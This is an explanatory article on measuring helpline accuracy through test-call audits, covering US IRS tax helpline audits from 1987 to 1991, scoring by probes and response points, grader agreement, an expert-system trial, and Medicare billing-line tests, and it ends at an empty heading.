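# Measuring the accuracy of AI advice against audited call-centre staff

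## What a test-call audit measures

A test-call audit measures how often a telephone helpline answers questions correctly. An auditor calls the helpline posing as a member of the public and asks a prepared question whose answer the auditor already knows. The employee who answers, called the agent, should not know that the call is a test. The auditor scores the agent's answer, repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times, and publishes the share of correct answers. Tax and benefits helplines suit the method because their rules are complex enough that trained staff make mistakes, but definite enough that an answer is usually right or wrong.

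National audit offices, which examine government on behalf of a legislature, run many of these audits. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Call Centres* (2017) draws partly on 255 calls that its auditors made to the Canada Revenue Agency. Agencies also test themselves. In 1989 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had eight employees call its helpline for eleven weeks. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, listened in on a random sample of those calls and scored them again. *Monitoring the Accuracy and Administration of IRS' 1989 Test Call Survey* (GAO, 1990) sets out the questions and scoring rules. Inspectors general work inside a government department but independently of the officials they check. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) checks the IRS.

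Callers who act on a wrong answer may file an incorrect return, miss a deadline, pay the wrong amount of tax or never claim a benefit they are entitled to. In the United States the caller generally bears the loss, even when a government employee caused it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, drew a disability annuity and drove a school bus part-time. In 1986 he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing the annuity. The specialist described a rule that Congress had replaced four years earlier, under which he would lose the annuity only after two consecutive years of high earnings, and gave him an outdated form with the same mistake. Richmond took on overtime, exceeded the new one-year limit and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.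 The Court refused to restore the money, reasoning that only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. It also feared that the government would give the public less advice if it were liable for mistakes.

Richmond got his advice in person, but people who get advice by telephone are no better protected. *Tax Court Ruling* (Berry, 2026) describes a couple who said an IRS representative had assured them by telephone that they would owe no interest on an amended return. In July 2026 the US Tax Court left them owing about $5,400, in part because oral advice does not bind the IRS. According to *Detrimental Reliance on IRS Guidance* (Cauble, 2015), this rule falls hardest on people with little money. A company can pay the IRS for a private letter ruling, a formal written opinion it can rely on. Someone who cannot afford one calls the free helpline, and if the answer is wrong, that person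 usually still owes the tax and can at best hope to avoid the penalties.

### One call, from question to score

In an invented example, a household with an income below $20,000 can claim a heating grant of $600 a year. If anyone in the household is 65 or older, the income limit rises to $24,000. Claims close on 31 March.

The auditor writes a question in words a real caller might use, such as "I make about $22,000 a year. Can I get the heating grant?" This is a general question because an agent can answer it without opening the caller's file, unlike an account-specific question such as "Has my claim gone through?" The auditor also writes a background sheet of facts that the test caller reveals only when the agent asks. In this example, the caller lives with her father, who is 71 and has no income, and she has not yet claimed the grant.

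Before the first call, the auditor fixes the answer key, the written statement of what a correct answer must contain. For the heating grant it has four entries:

- Probe: the agent asks whether anyone in the household is 65 or older.
- Response point 1: yes, the household qualifies.
- Response point 2: the claim must arrive by 31 March.
- Response point 3: the name of the claim form.

A probe is a question the agent must ask to learn a fact that the answer depends on. A response point is one item of content that the answer key requires or rewards. For example, a key might require one probe and two response points for a correct answer, and a third response point for a complete one. The IRS and GAO used the same pattern in their 1989 keys. In one of their questions, the caller asks whether an unemployed father has to file a tax return. The answer is yes, but the agent earned credit only after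 establishing the father's unemployment benefit, age and filing status.

The audit requires agents to probe because callers don't know the rules, and so don't know which facts to volunteer. The woman asking about heating, for example, has no reason to mention her father's age. Instead of asking, an agent can give a conditional answer ("yes, if someone at home is 65 or older; otherwise no"), which serves her equally well.

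The call can now go several ways.

| What happens on the call | What to call it | Score under this key |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about ages, says yes and gives the deadline | Correct answer | Correct |
| The agent asks nothing and says that $22,000 is over the limit | Wrong answer after a missed probe | Incorrect; the caller forgoes $600 |
| The agent asks nothing and says yes | Right by luck | Incorrect, because the probe is missing |
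| The agent asks about ages, says yes and never mentions the deadline | Partial answer | Incorrect, though every word was true |
| The agent tells the caller to look at the grant's web page | Referral | Depends on the audit's rule |
| The line goes dead while the caller is on hold | Non-answer | Depends on the audit's rule |

A partial answer contains no false statement but omits something the caller needs. Here a caller who takes her time and claims in April gets nothing. Auditors often call an answer accurate if nothing in it was wrong and complete if it left out nothing needed, although each audit draws the line between the two differently. Partial answers cause more argument than mistakes. In 1989 the IRS wanted to count some of them as "right", and GAO objected that they could mislead. A referral sends the caller to another person, office or page instead of answering. It may be the most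 responsible thing an untrained agent can do, and the Canadian auditors of 2017 gave full credit to an agent who did not know the answer and passed the caller to a senior colleague. A non-answer ends the contact with no answer, for example through a disconnection, a closed office or a refusal.

These rules greatly affect the accuracy rate, which is the number of correct answers divided by a base the auditor chooses. For example, 400 test calls on the heating grant might produce 240 correct answers, 40 partial answers, 40 wrong answers, 40 referrals, and 40 calls that never reached an agent. The accuracy rate is 60 percent of all calls made. If the auditor leaves out the calls that never connected, it is 240 out of 360, or 67 percent. If the auditor also leaves out the referrals, because those agents did not attempt an answer, it rises to 75 percent. Counting partial answers as correct as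 well brings it to 88 percent. A published accuracy rate therefore means little until the reader knows its base and how the auditor treated partial answers and referrals.

### Listening to calls and replaying them

Test calls are one of three ways to measure agents. The others are listening to real calls as they happen and playing back recordings. The IRS has tried all three, and Rosage compares them from inside the agency in *The Evolution of IRS Telephone Quality Measures*.

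The IRS first had managers sit beside their staff and listen to calls. A manager could correct a mistake on the spot, but agents knew when someone was judging them and could take extra care. The managers were also scoring their own teams, and their accuracy figures were very high and disagreed with GAO's. Listening remotely without the agent's knowledge removes the first problem, and the IRS dealt with the second in 1997 by moving the work to a central team of reviewers. These reviewers still listened to calls live, so they waited on hold along with the taxpayer, had only their own notes if a call site disputed a score, and lost the call when an agent transferred it to another site.

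Recordings solve most of these problems. A reviewer can skip the hold music, replay an unclear sentence and ask a specialist for a second opinion. With suitable equipment, the reviewer can also join up the pieces of a transferred call. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recordings drawn at random from nearly 3.8 million calls to five IRS telephone lines. The great advantage of both live listening and recordings over test calls is that the callers are real. Their questions arrive in the proportions in which the public asks them (the question mix), and many concern the caller's own account.

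A test caller can ask hardly any account-specific questions, because the agent must first verify the caller's identity and open a file, and an invented taxpayer has no file. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), only around 20 percent of the calls that the agency's staff answered were general ones that a test caller could imitate. The auditors therefore placed test calls for general questions and reviewed recordings to cover account-specific ones as well. Agents also learn to spot test calls. Rosage writes that IRS staff often could after a time, even though the questions changed periodically, and Canadian agents told auditors in 2017 that they recognised the voices of the colleagues who rang to test them.

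In a test call, the auditor knows the caller's true situation because the auditor wrote it. A reviewer with a recording knows only what the two people said and what the caller's file contains. One of Cauble's invented examples shows what such a reviewer can miss. Ms. Kennedy, who earns $30,000 a year, calls the IRS to ask about the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers that is far more generous to those with a qualifying child. Her son Brian, who lives with her, is 27 and has a disability that makes him a qualifying child at any age. The agent asks only how old he is and tells her that he does not count, costing her $1,254. A reviewer playing back that call would hear the agent correctly apply the ordinary age limit to a 27-year-old. Unless Brian's disability appeared in the file, the reviewer could not tell that the advice was wrong. In a test call, the disability would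 be on the background sheet, so the auditor would mark the answer wrong.

A careful reviewer can still notice that the agent should have asked more questions. TIGTA's auditors did so in 2026, when they treated insufficient probing as a form of inaccurate information. But they were judging the agent's procedure without knowing whether the caller was misinformed. Reviewers also make mistakes. In a 2019 audit, TIGTA checked calls that the IRS's own quality reviewers had scored and concluded that those reviewers had misjudged the accuracy of 7.2 percent of the tax-law calls and 4.3 percent of the account calls.

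Recordings also leave out callers who never got through. IRS representatives answered more than 28 million calls in the 2025 fiscal year, out of more than 68 million attempts. In the other 40 million attempts, some callers only wanted a recorded message and others gave up in the queue. A test caller can log every failed attempt as a non-answer and include it in the total.

### How far chance can move the result

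Any audit covers a sample of the calls that it might have made, and another sample would have given a slightly different rate. The margin of error puts a size on that luck. For a proportion p that comes from n independent calls, the usual 95 percent margin is

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

If agents answer 60 percent of 400 independent calls correctly, then p is 0.6 and n is 400. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.4 gives 0.24, and dividing that by 400 gives 0.0006. The square root of 0.0006 is about 0.0245, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.048. The margin is therefore about 4.8 percentage points either way, so the auditor can report a rate of 60 percent with a range of roughly 55 to 65. The "95 percent" means that if the audit were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin to 2.4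 points would take four times as many calls, or 1,600.

The formula assumes that the 400 calls are independent. If they repeat the same few questions, the true margin is wider than the formula gives, an effect known as clustering. The formula is also unreliable for very small samples, such as a test of half a dozen questions. It covers only random sampling error, so an auditor who picks unusually hard questions, or whose answer key contains a mistake, will get a misleading rate even if the margin is narrow.

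### Chatbots and the human baseline

Government agencies now offer chatbots that answer many of the general questions people used to ask an agent. In 2025 the Office of the Auditor General of Canada audited both, making 167 test calls to the tax agency's staff and asking its chatbot six tax questions. Judging whether a chatbot is good enough requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task. Decades of helpline audits have produced accuracy rates that could serve as this baseline, but chatbots may be tested under different conditions. A chatbot never leaves a caller on hold, and its tester may type every relevant fact into the first message, so it doesn't need to ask for any. It may also refer people to a web page far more often than an agent would, and a lenient scoring rule could count every referral as correct. Before comparing a chatbot's accuracy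 rate with a helpline's, we need to decide which conditions must be the same for both.

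## The US tax helpline, 1987 to 1991

Between 1978 and 1988 GAO tested the IRS helpline six times for two subcommittees of the House of Representatives. GAO staff wrote the questions, made the calls and scored the answers. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1986) reports that agents answered 83 percent of the questions accurately in 1986.

The 1987 results looked worse than the previous year's. GAO staff placed 918 calls between 17 February and 20 March 1987 and asked 21 questions. *22% of IRS Phone Advice Is Wrong, Study Finds*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that 22 percent of the answers were wrong and another 15 percent were correct but incomplete. The remaining 63 percent were correct and complete. The IRS commissioner, Lawrence Gibbs, blamed a lack of training among seasonal staff and changing tax law.

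GAO's *Tax Administration* (1987) gave the final 1987 result, which covered 1,574 calls and classed 79 percent of answers as correct and 21 percent as incorrect. It no longer listed incomplete answers separately. GAO almost certainly counted them as correct, since 79 percent is close to the sum of the earlier figures for correct answers (63 percent) and incomplete ones (15 percent).

In 1988 GAO made 1,908 calls to 29 IRS call sites and got 1,733 answers to 20 questions. It reported 64 percent correct and 36 percent incorrect, compared with 79 percent correct in 1987. The evidence points to a cause other than a change in scoring for this apparent fall of 15 points. In *IRS' Correspondence With Taxpayers and its Telephone Assistance Program* (Stathis, 1988), Jennie Stathis, the GAO official who presented the result to Congress, compared the two rates but warned that tax reform had forced GAO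 to change its questions too much for a strict comparison. She mentioned no change in scoring, which would have been the more important warning, because counting partial answers as incorrect would have lowered the 1987 rate to 63 percent and eliminated the fall.

The published rates show how much the questions changed. In 1987 agents answered 56 percent correctly when the question required a probe and 90 percent when it did not. In 1988 the two rates were 61 percent, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1989), and 78 percent. If p is the share of answers that came from questions requiring a probe, the overall rates imply:

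1987: 56p + 90(1 − p) = 79, so p = 0.32

1988: 61p + 78(1 − p) = 64, so p = 0.82

Most of the 15-point fall between 1987 and 1988 came from GAO's choice of questions. Questions that required a probe accounted for about a third of the answers in 1987 and about four-fifths in 1988. If accuracy on each type of question had stayed the same, the 1987 agents would have scored 62 percent on the 1988 mix, slightly below what agents scored in 1988. The 1988 agents would have scored 73 percent on the 1987 mix, six points below what agents scored in 1987.

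The IRS ran its own test calls in 1988 and got a higher accuracy figure than GAO. The Los Angeles Times reported in *But Agency's 'Assisters' Could Use Some Help* that by April the IRS had made 15,000 calls and scored 72.1 percent of the answers correct, while GAO's figure to date was 62 percent. The IRS had already lowered its February figure from 74.8 to 70.7 percent after consulting GAO about its method.

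The IRS had also dropped eight of its original 42 questions. GAO reviewed all eight and agreed with the decision, which had looked suspicious because agents were doing badly on them. Some questions were vague, some had more than one right answer, and some had answer keys that demanded more than the question needed. Stathis attributed these flaws to a lack of pretesting.

Congress now had two accuracy rates for the same helpline, about ten points apart. GAO thought the IRS should be the main monitor of its own accuracy, as long as someone outside the agency could check its work. The two agencies therefore agreed on a single test for 1989, which the IRS would run and GAO would monitor.

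### The joint test of 1989

The IRS took its new questions from real calls, a process two of its statisticians describe in *The IRS Test Call Program* (Batcher and Scheuren). In March 1988 each call site wrote down callers' opening questions during two three-hour blocks. About 1,000 of these concerned individual tax law. The statisticians sampled about 200, taking more from the topics that callers raised most often, and based a test question on each. After technical review they combined some of these with questions from 1988 to make a core of 85 to 90. GAO and the IRS then went through the list together and each struck out several, leaving 62.

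The eight callers, based in Washington, put these questions to 29 sites from 6 February to 21 April. They placed a call every ten minutes and asked one question per call. Most had worked as agents, and the IRS sent the others to a field office to learn the job. During each call they recorded which probes and response points they heard, rather than judging the answer as a whole, and a computer later applied the scoring rule. They asked 29 of the questions at every site every week, to show the trend, and spread the other 33 over the season.

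The callers completed 14,876 of the 16,368 scheduled calls. They scored 9,342 of the completed calls, or 62.8 percent, as correct. The table shows the result for each subject and the subject's share of real inquiries about individual tax law.

| Category | Test questions | Share of real inquiries | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing information | 4 | 15.5% | 68.3% |
| Dependants, exemptions and filing status | 7 | 11.0% | 66.7% |
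| Individual income | 8 | 10.4% | 62.7% |
| Capital gains and losses | 6 | 11.3% | 44.9% |
| Pensions and deferred compensation | 10 | 19.3% | 65.3% |
| Adjustments and deductions | 12 | 15.5% | 59.8% |
| Tax computation, credits and payments | 15 | 17.0% | 67.7% |

The IRS weighted its results so that popular subjects counted for more. In 1989 this made almost no difference, because six of the seven rates were within nine points of one another. Weighting the rates by real inquiries gives 62.9 percent, the same as weighting them by the number of test questions.

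GAO's 95 percent range for the rate of correct answers on capital gains, 41.3 to 48.5 percent, does not allow for the choice of six particular questions. In Batcher and Scheuren's weekly figures, which cover only the questions that callers repeated every week, the capital gains rate stayed between 29 and 41 percent, so staff must have done much better on the other capital gains questions. A different set of six questions could easily have produced a rate well outside GAO's range.

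Accuracy also varied by site, from 52.0 percent in Newark to 73.0 percent in Omaha. The IRS commissioner asked GAO to leave the site table out of its report, arguing that the samples were too small for useful ranges. GAO kept the table and printed the range beside each rate. The margins of error were about 5 to 6.4 points, too wide to rank sites with similar rates but narrow enough to separate Newark from Omaha. Several of the weakest sites were in or near large cities, where the IRS struggled to compete with private employers for staff. Stathis told Congress in *Status of the 1989 Tax Return Filing Season* that 35 percent of the people hired for one Los Angeles training class in February 1989 dropped out or failed (Stathis, 1989).

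### Scoring by probes and response points

GAO and the IRS agreed to count two kinds of answer as passes. A "correct" answer met the minimum the IRS expected of its agents, and a "correct and complete" answer went beyond it. The 62.8 percent includes both. All other answers counted as incorrect because they could lead to a wrong result on a taxpayer's return.

Of the 62 questions, 14 required no probes and 48 required at least one. Of those 48, 29 required one probe, 16 required two and 3 required three. An agent who knew the tax code perfectly but never asked the caller anything could therefore pass at most 14 questions, or 23 percent, unless the scorer accepted a conditional answer in place of a probe.

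The question about the unemployed father required three probes. The caller gives the father's wages before he lost his job, mentions that he then drew unemployment benefit, and asks whether he must file a return. The answer key had six entries:

- P1: the agent asks how much unemployment benefit he received.
- P2: the agent asks his age, or whether he is 65 or older.
- P3: the agent asks his filing status, or whether he is married.
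- R1: yes, he must file.
- R2: his unemployment benefit is taxable.
- R3: his total income is above the filing threshold, which was $4,950.

The scoring rule was:

correct = P1 and P2 and P3 and R1 and (R2 or R3)

A "correct and complete" answer needed both R2 and R3.

The father's wages alone are below the threshold, but the benefit takes him over it, so an agent who doesn't ask about the benefit may say that he doesn't need to file. His age and marital status also matter because the threshold was higher for people of 65 or older and for couples filing together. The background sheet lists him as single and under 65.

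| What the agent does | What is missing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing and says he must file | P1, P2, P3 and a reason | Incorrect |
| Asks nothing and says he must file because the benefit is taxable | P1, P2, P3 | Incorrect |
| Asks about the benefit and his age, then says he must file because the benefit is taxable | P3 | Incorrect |
| Asks all three questions and says only that he must file | R2 or R3 | Incorrect |
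| Asks all three and says he must file because the benefit is taxable | Nothing | Correct |
| Does the same and adds that his total income is above the threshold | Nothing | Correct and complete |

All six agents tell the caller the right thing to do, but four of them fail. The rule is strict because agents can easily guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. An agent who says "yes, he must file" without asking anything would say the same about a 66-year-old father with the same income, and would be wrong. The 62.8 percent therefore measures how often agents reached the right answer by a method that would also work for other callers. Some of the 37.2 percent who failed had given advice that would have led this caller to file correctly, but the published results do not show how many.

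In principle, GAO also accepted a conditional answer, such as "yes, if he is single and under 65". The published rule for this question doesn't include conditional answers, so a scorer who heard one had to decide whether it made up for the missing probes.

### How far two graders agreed

GAO planned to listen in on a random sample of 830 scheduled calls. It lost 244 of them, mostly because a caller was absent, a site was too busy to reach or the monitoring equipment failed. It discarded nine more because the test caller had strayed from the script, for example by volunteering a fact that the agent should have asked for. That left 577 calls.

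GAO scored 391 of these as correct and the IRS scored 377. With the IRS's weighting, the rates were 67.2 and 65.8 percent. The two agencies scored 60 calls differently, but some of these disagreements cancelled out in the totals. GAO passed 38 answers that the IRS failed, and the IRS passed 22 that GAO failed. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether an agent's wording was close enough to the probe or response in the key.

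The graders therefore agreed on 517 of 577 calls, or 89.6 percent. That figure flatters them, because two people who both pass about two-thirds of the answers will often agree by luck. If GAO passed 67.8 percent at random and the IRS passed 65.3 percent at random, they would both pass a call 44.3 percent of the time and both fail it 11.2 percent of the time. Luck alone would produce agreement on about 55.4 percent of calls. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, compares what the graders achieved above that level with the most they could have achieved:

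kappa = (0.896 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.554) = 0.77

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By the usual rules of thumb, 0.77 is substantial agreement. GAO's published figures are slightly inconsistent, since 38 minus 22 is 16 but 391 minus 377 is 14. This two-call discrepancy could change kappa by only about 0.01.

GAO concluded that the difference between the two accuracy rates was not statistically significant, though the result was borderline. If each of the 60 disputed calls were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 22 would occur about one time in twenty. If the IRS callers' scoring was biased at all, it was too strict, which would have lowered the published rate slightly.

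Agreement between graders cannot reveal a mistake in the answer key, because both sides used the same one. It also does not show that every caller asked the questions in the same way. Batcher and Scheuren found that the eight callers fell into two groups whose average results differed by 12.5 points in the second week of testing. The callers met daily to discuss problems, and the gap shrank to 0.6 points by the end of the season, but the median weekly gap was 5.9 points. Differences in tone, pace, small hints or strictness in recording answers could have caused these gaps. GAO and the IRS repeated their comparison on 245 calls in March 1990 and agreed on about 94 percent of them, according to *IRS' Budget Request for Fiscal Year 1991* (Stathis, 1990).

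### The dispute over "right" answers

About two weeks into the 1989 test, the IRS decided that the agreed rule was too harsh, because on certain questions agents were giving answers that it considered "not wrong" although they fell short of the key. It created a new category for these answers, called "right", and proposed to count them as correct. In March it published an accuracy rate of 69.2 percent on the 29 weekly questions. Stathis told Congress that the rate for the same questions and period was 60.4 percent under the agreed rule. The new category had moved about nine answers in every hundred from fail to pass, which was more than a fifth of all the failures.

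GAO's published example concerned selling a home. At that time a seller could postpone the tax on the profit by replacing the home within a set period, normally two years. In the test question, a couple working in Germany ask whether they can have longer. They can, because people in their position have four years, but they must also be living in the new home by then. The key required no probes and two response points, the four-year period and the need to move in. An agent who gave only the four-year period counted as incorrect under the agreed rule but "right" under the IRS's.

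The IRS argued that it would be unfair to tell Congress and the public that these answers were wrong, because they would not necessarily lead anyone to file an inaccurate return. The background sheet gives this some support, since the couple expect to be abroad for about three years and might well move into the new home in time without being told to. GAO replied that such answers were incomplete and potentially misleading. If the couple bought a house in the third year, let it to tenants and stayed abroad for two more years, they would owe tax that the agent had led them to think they had postponed.

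Both sides had a reasonable argument about the label. The single "incorrect" category did not distinguish an omission that harms some callers from a false statement that harms nearly all of them. GAO had reported wrong and incomplete answers separately in its interim figures of 1987, and doing so again would have addressed the IRS's complaint without raising the accuracy rate.

The IRS had a much weaker case on timing, because it changed the rule after seeing the answers and only in the direction that improved its score. *IRS' Telephone Assistance Program* (1989) summarises GAO's testimony that the inconsistent scoring raised questions about the validity and integrity of the results. In July 1989 the IRS agreed to report only rates based on the jointly agreed rule, starting in 1990. The 62.8 percent figure for the whole 1989 season also follows that rule.

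### Better advice or practice for the test

Scores then rose quickly. On the joint test, agents answered 77 percent of questions correctly in 1990 (GAO, *Tax Administration*, 1990) and 84 percent in 1991, one point short of the IRS's goal (GAO, *Tax Administration*, 1991). GAO also ran its own smaller tests in 1989 and 1990.

| Year | Who made the calls | Questions | Answers scored | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
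| 1987 | GAO | 21 | 1,574 | 79% |
| 1988 | GAO | 20 | 1,733 | 64% |
| 1988 | IRS | 34 | about 15,000 | 72% |
| 1989 | GAO | 22 | 824 | 66% |
| 1989 | IRS, with GAO monitoring | 62 | 14,876 | 63% |
| 1990 | GAO | 20 | 1,261 | 78% |
| 1990 | IRS, with GAO monitoring | – | – | 77% |
| 1991 | IRS | – | – | 84% |

The rows for 1988 and 1989 show how much changing the questions can distort a comparison between years. The IRS's rate fell by nine points between those years, while GAO's rose by two. Batcher and Scheuren thought that accuracy had really declined, although they acknowledged that new questions had made the comparison less clear. GAO asked 11 of its questions in both years, and its rate on those fell from 72 to 64 percent. Agents did about as well as before on ten of them, and nearly all of the fall came from one question about the earned income credit. One question in a set of 11 can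 move the average by as much as nine points.

The rise in GAO's rate from 66 percent in 1989 to 78 percent in 1990 is more reliable, because GAO asked the same 20 questions in both years. A change in the mix of questions therefore cannot explain it, but agents might have learned the answers to those questions rather than become better at giving advice.

The IRS credited the gain to more attention from managers, a more stable and experienced workforce, and a new written guide. For each tax topic, the guide listed the questions an agent should ask and the points an answer should contain. The IRS national office wrote it because GAO and the IRS had found, while designing the 1989 test questions, that the IRS had no agreed standard for what agents should ask or say. The guide agents worked from had the same format as the answer keys used to score them.

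Managers also had stronger reasons to care about the score. In a survey reported in GAO's *Tax Administration* (1992), only 13 of the 29 site managers had a numerical accuracy goal in their performance contracts in 1989, but all 29 did in 1991. Test calls made up 4 percent of the time site managers spent monitoring agents in 1989 and 15 percent in 1991. Some sites rewarded staff who had high accuracy rates. The IRS also used its 1989 test results to decide which subjects to cover in training.

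There are good reasons to doubt that agents simply memorised the questions. The 1989 test averaged only about three calls per agent over eleven weeks, so few agents would have heard the same question twice. If agents had learned the 29 questions asked every week, they should have begun to score higher on those than on the other 33, but Batcher and Scheuren found virtually no difference between the weekly questions and the full set of 62. They also found the test results highly consistent with the monitoring of real calls at two sites and with transcripts of whole conversations. However, these checks cover 1989, before the guide came into general use and the rate jumped.

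The best evidence that agents really improved in the later years is that calls got longer. GAO found that in 1991 agents were taking more time to establish the details of a caller's situation before answering, which made it harder for callers to get through. Agents who had only learned to recognise test calls would have had no reason to spend extra time on real callers. It appears that agents were asking everyone more questions, which was the skill the test rewarded most and the one whose absence had caused most of the failures. The evidence that their advice also improved on subjects the guide did not cover is much weaker.

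Training had done little to teach new agents to probe callers. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1991), a report on training, found that the written tests in the basic course covered only about half of its objectives. The tests relied heavily on yes-or-no questions, although the IRS told agents to avoid yes-or-no answers on the job, and they did not properly test whether a trainee could probe. Managers at 25 of the 29 sites told GAO that written guides had helped accuracy in 1991, and agents in discussion groups at four of five sites named the guide as the reason for the improvement. The agents' opinions are useful evidence because they used the guide daily, but they already knew the accuracy scores when they explained the improvement.

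Part of the gain in accuracy came from a decision that made it harder for callers to get through, which the accuracy rate does not measure. In 1990 the IRS was short of money and cut both staff and telephone lines. In earlier years it had met heavy demand by hiring temporary employees or borrowing staff from related work. Stathis reported that it chose not to do so in 1990 because less-trained people would have lowered accuracy. GAO's callers reached an agent on the first attempt 69 percent of the time in 1989 and 55 percent in 1990. Callers who got through in 1990 received much better advice, but the chance that a single attempt produced a correct answer (the first-attempt rate multiplied by GAO's accuracy rate) fell from about 46 percent to about 43 percent.

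### The Boston computer

The IRS also tried to improve probing with software. It tested an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, at its Boston site. The agent typed a key word such as "capital gains", and the screen showed a question to ask the caller. Each reply brought up the next question until the program reached an answer. By 1990 the system covered about 100 tax topics and ran on about 140 workstations. For the test, all agents who took first calls had to use it without paper references. If the system did not cover a question, they had to pass the caller to a more experienced colleague, even if they knew the answer.

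GAO's *TSIS Needs Further Testing* (1991) reports that when the program covered a question and the agent used it properly, the answer was correct every time. But the program did not cover about 62 percent of the questions that taxpayers asked. Agents also often used it incorrectly, or ignored it when it would have helped, and in those cases their accuracy was 43 percent. They answered 11.7 calls an hour in 1990, down from 15.1 the year before. The program slowed them down on simple questions, which they could answer faster without it.

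The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because it excludes every call on which the agent misunderstood the caller, chose the wrong topic or gave up on the program. A tool that people often misuse will produce many such calls. The accuracy of the whole site with the program in place is what matters to the public.

The measurements conflicted on whether the program improved accuracy. In the IRS's test calls, Boston's accuracy rose by 21 points between 1989 and 1990, compared with 14 points nationally. However, three sites without the program gained about as much as Boston, and 24 sites gained at least ten points. The official in charge of the evaluation added that test callers could not tell whether an agent had used the program. In GAO's own calls early in 1990, Boston scored 72 percent and the other sites averaged 78 percent. If GAO spread its 1,261 scored calls evenly across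 sites, Boston received about 43 of them. The margin of error on its score would then be about plus or minus 13 points, so the six-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

A companion trial in Dallas compared thirty agents who looked up IRS publications on a computer with thirty who used the paper versions over the same period. The Dallas evaluators scored real calls and found the computer group slightly more accurate, at almost 94 percent against about 90. In the IRS's test calls, the computer group was much less accurate, at 76 percent against more than 86. The evaluators trusted their own measure because it used real callers and a larger sample. GAO trusted the test calls because it knew that experts had carefully checked the questions and answers.

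Sample size may explain part of the conflict. If the Dallas agents received the 1989 average of three test calls each, each group's rate would rest on about 90 calls, and a ten-point gap between two groups of that size could be due to chance. Both measures may also have been right. Real callers often ask simple questions, which either group would answer well, while most test questions required agents to ask the caller for more details, and a searchable library of publications does not remind them to do so.

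The IRS wanted to install the combined system at all 32 of its sites and expected to spend $250 million on it by 1998. In 1991 it added the expert system at Philadelphia, but it reorganised the staff there into specialist teams at the same time, so nobody could separate the effect of the software from that of the new teams. The White House budget office had already refused the $41 million the IRS requested for 1992. GAO recommended a test that would measure the software's benefits apart from those of better management, and the IRS agreed to keep testing before it installed the system nationwide.

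## Medicare helplines in the United States, 2002 to 2006

The Boston expert system put tax knowledge on the agent's screen so that agents did not have to memorise it. By 2004 a much larger helpline, 1-800-MEDICARE, worked on the same principle, with agents reading out prepared answers to anyone who called with a question. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for elderly and disabled people. It covered about 41 million people at the time and is run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Doctors' offices had separate lines for billing questions. GAO, which became the Government Accountability Office in 2004, tested both services and found accuracy rates from 4 percent to 67 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions and answer keys.

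### The billing lines

Doctors bill Medicare by submitting claims with a code for each service and sometimes a modifier, a short extra code that marks special circumstances. If the modifier is wrong or missing, Medicare may refuse the claim or pay the wrong amount. The carriers, the companies that processed these claims, ran 34 call centres. According to GAO's *Medicare* (July 2004), the centres received more than 21 million inquiries in the 2003 fiscal year, and agents handled about 10 million of them. Most were account-specific, such as whether a claim had gone through. CMS estimated that about 500,000 concerned billing rules and other policy. GAO tested only this kind of question, so its results cover about one in twenty of the calls that agents took.

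The first test, which GAO reported in 2002, consisted of 61 calls to five centres. Agents gave incorrect or incomplete answers to 85 percent of them, or all but about nine. With so few calls, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way.

For the second test, GAO took 18 questions from the lists of frequently asked questions on carriers' websites and let CMS object to any that seemed unfair. GAO dropped three, including one that was the subject of a lawsuit, and chose four of the remaining 15. Between 20 October and 3 November 2003, its staff asked each of the four questions 75 times, spreading the calls over all 34 centres. Callers said they were from GAO and were writing down the answer word for word, and they asked the agent to answer as if a doctor's office had called. When an agent gave a conditional answer, the caller asked for the answer in each case. Callers ended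 by asking whether the agent had anything to add. Only 12 of the 300 answers were correct and complete, even though the agents knew they were being tested.

| Question | Correct and complete | Partly correct or incomplete | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a patient between hospitals | 2 | 22 | 51 |
| Treatment by therapy students | 5 | 32 | 38 |
| Two operations on the same day | 1 | 36 | 38 |
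| An office visit and a procedure on the same day | 4 | 35 | 36 |
| All 300 calls | 12 (4%) | 125 (42%) | 163 (54%) |

To pass, an agent had to explain correctly how the billing policy applied, and either give the right billing codes or name a specific document that contained them. One question was whether a carrier could ever pay in full for a second operation by the same surgeon on the same day, in a separate session. It could, if the surgeon believed that extenuating circumstances existed and billed with modifier 22, and if the carrier agreed after reading the operative report. More than half the agents instead gave the general rule that Medicare pays in full for the first operation and at a reduced rate for the second, which is true but doesn't answer a question about exceptions.

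The requirement to give a code was almost enough by itself to keep the accuracy rate low. Two of the four answers included a modifier. In the 150 calls on those two questions, agents named a modifier only 16 times, and nine of those were wrong. Apart from the seven calls in which the agent gave the right modifier, a call could pass only if the agent named a document that contained it. Five calls passed. Even if agents had explained the policy better, the rate on these questions could not have risen much above 5 percent unless more of them had pointed callers to the right document.

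The answer key seems fair to the agents. CMS considered questions about coding a specific claim to be outside their job, but they could answer general questions about modifiers, and all four questions were general. The carriers had published the answers on their own websites, and CMS's coding experts checked the scores. Requiring the modifier also matches what a billing clerk needs, because a claim without it may fail.

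The 4 percent is therefore a fair measure of how often a clerk could have filed the claim correctly using only the answer given on the call. The 54 percent of answers that contained a mistake is a better measure of misinformation, since another 42 percent were partial rather than false. Counting those partial answers as correct would raise the accuracy rate to 46 percent.

CMS wrote no prepared answers to doctors' questions, so agents searched websites, manuals and paper bulletins. When GAO asked about therapy students, agents named 13 sources between them, and 12 were wrong or insufficient. The other contained GAO's exact question, but only part of the answer appeared beneath it and the rest was scattered through the document, so an agent who read out that part accurately would still have given an incomplete answer.

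### The public line in July 2004

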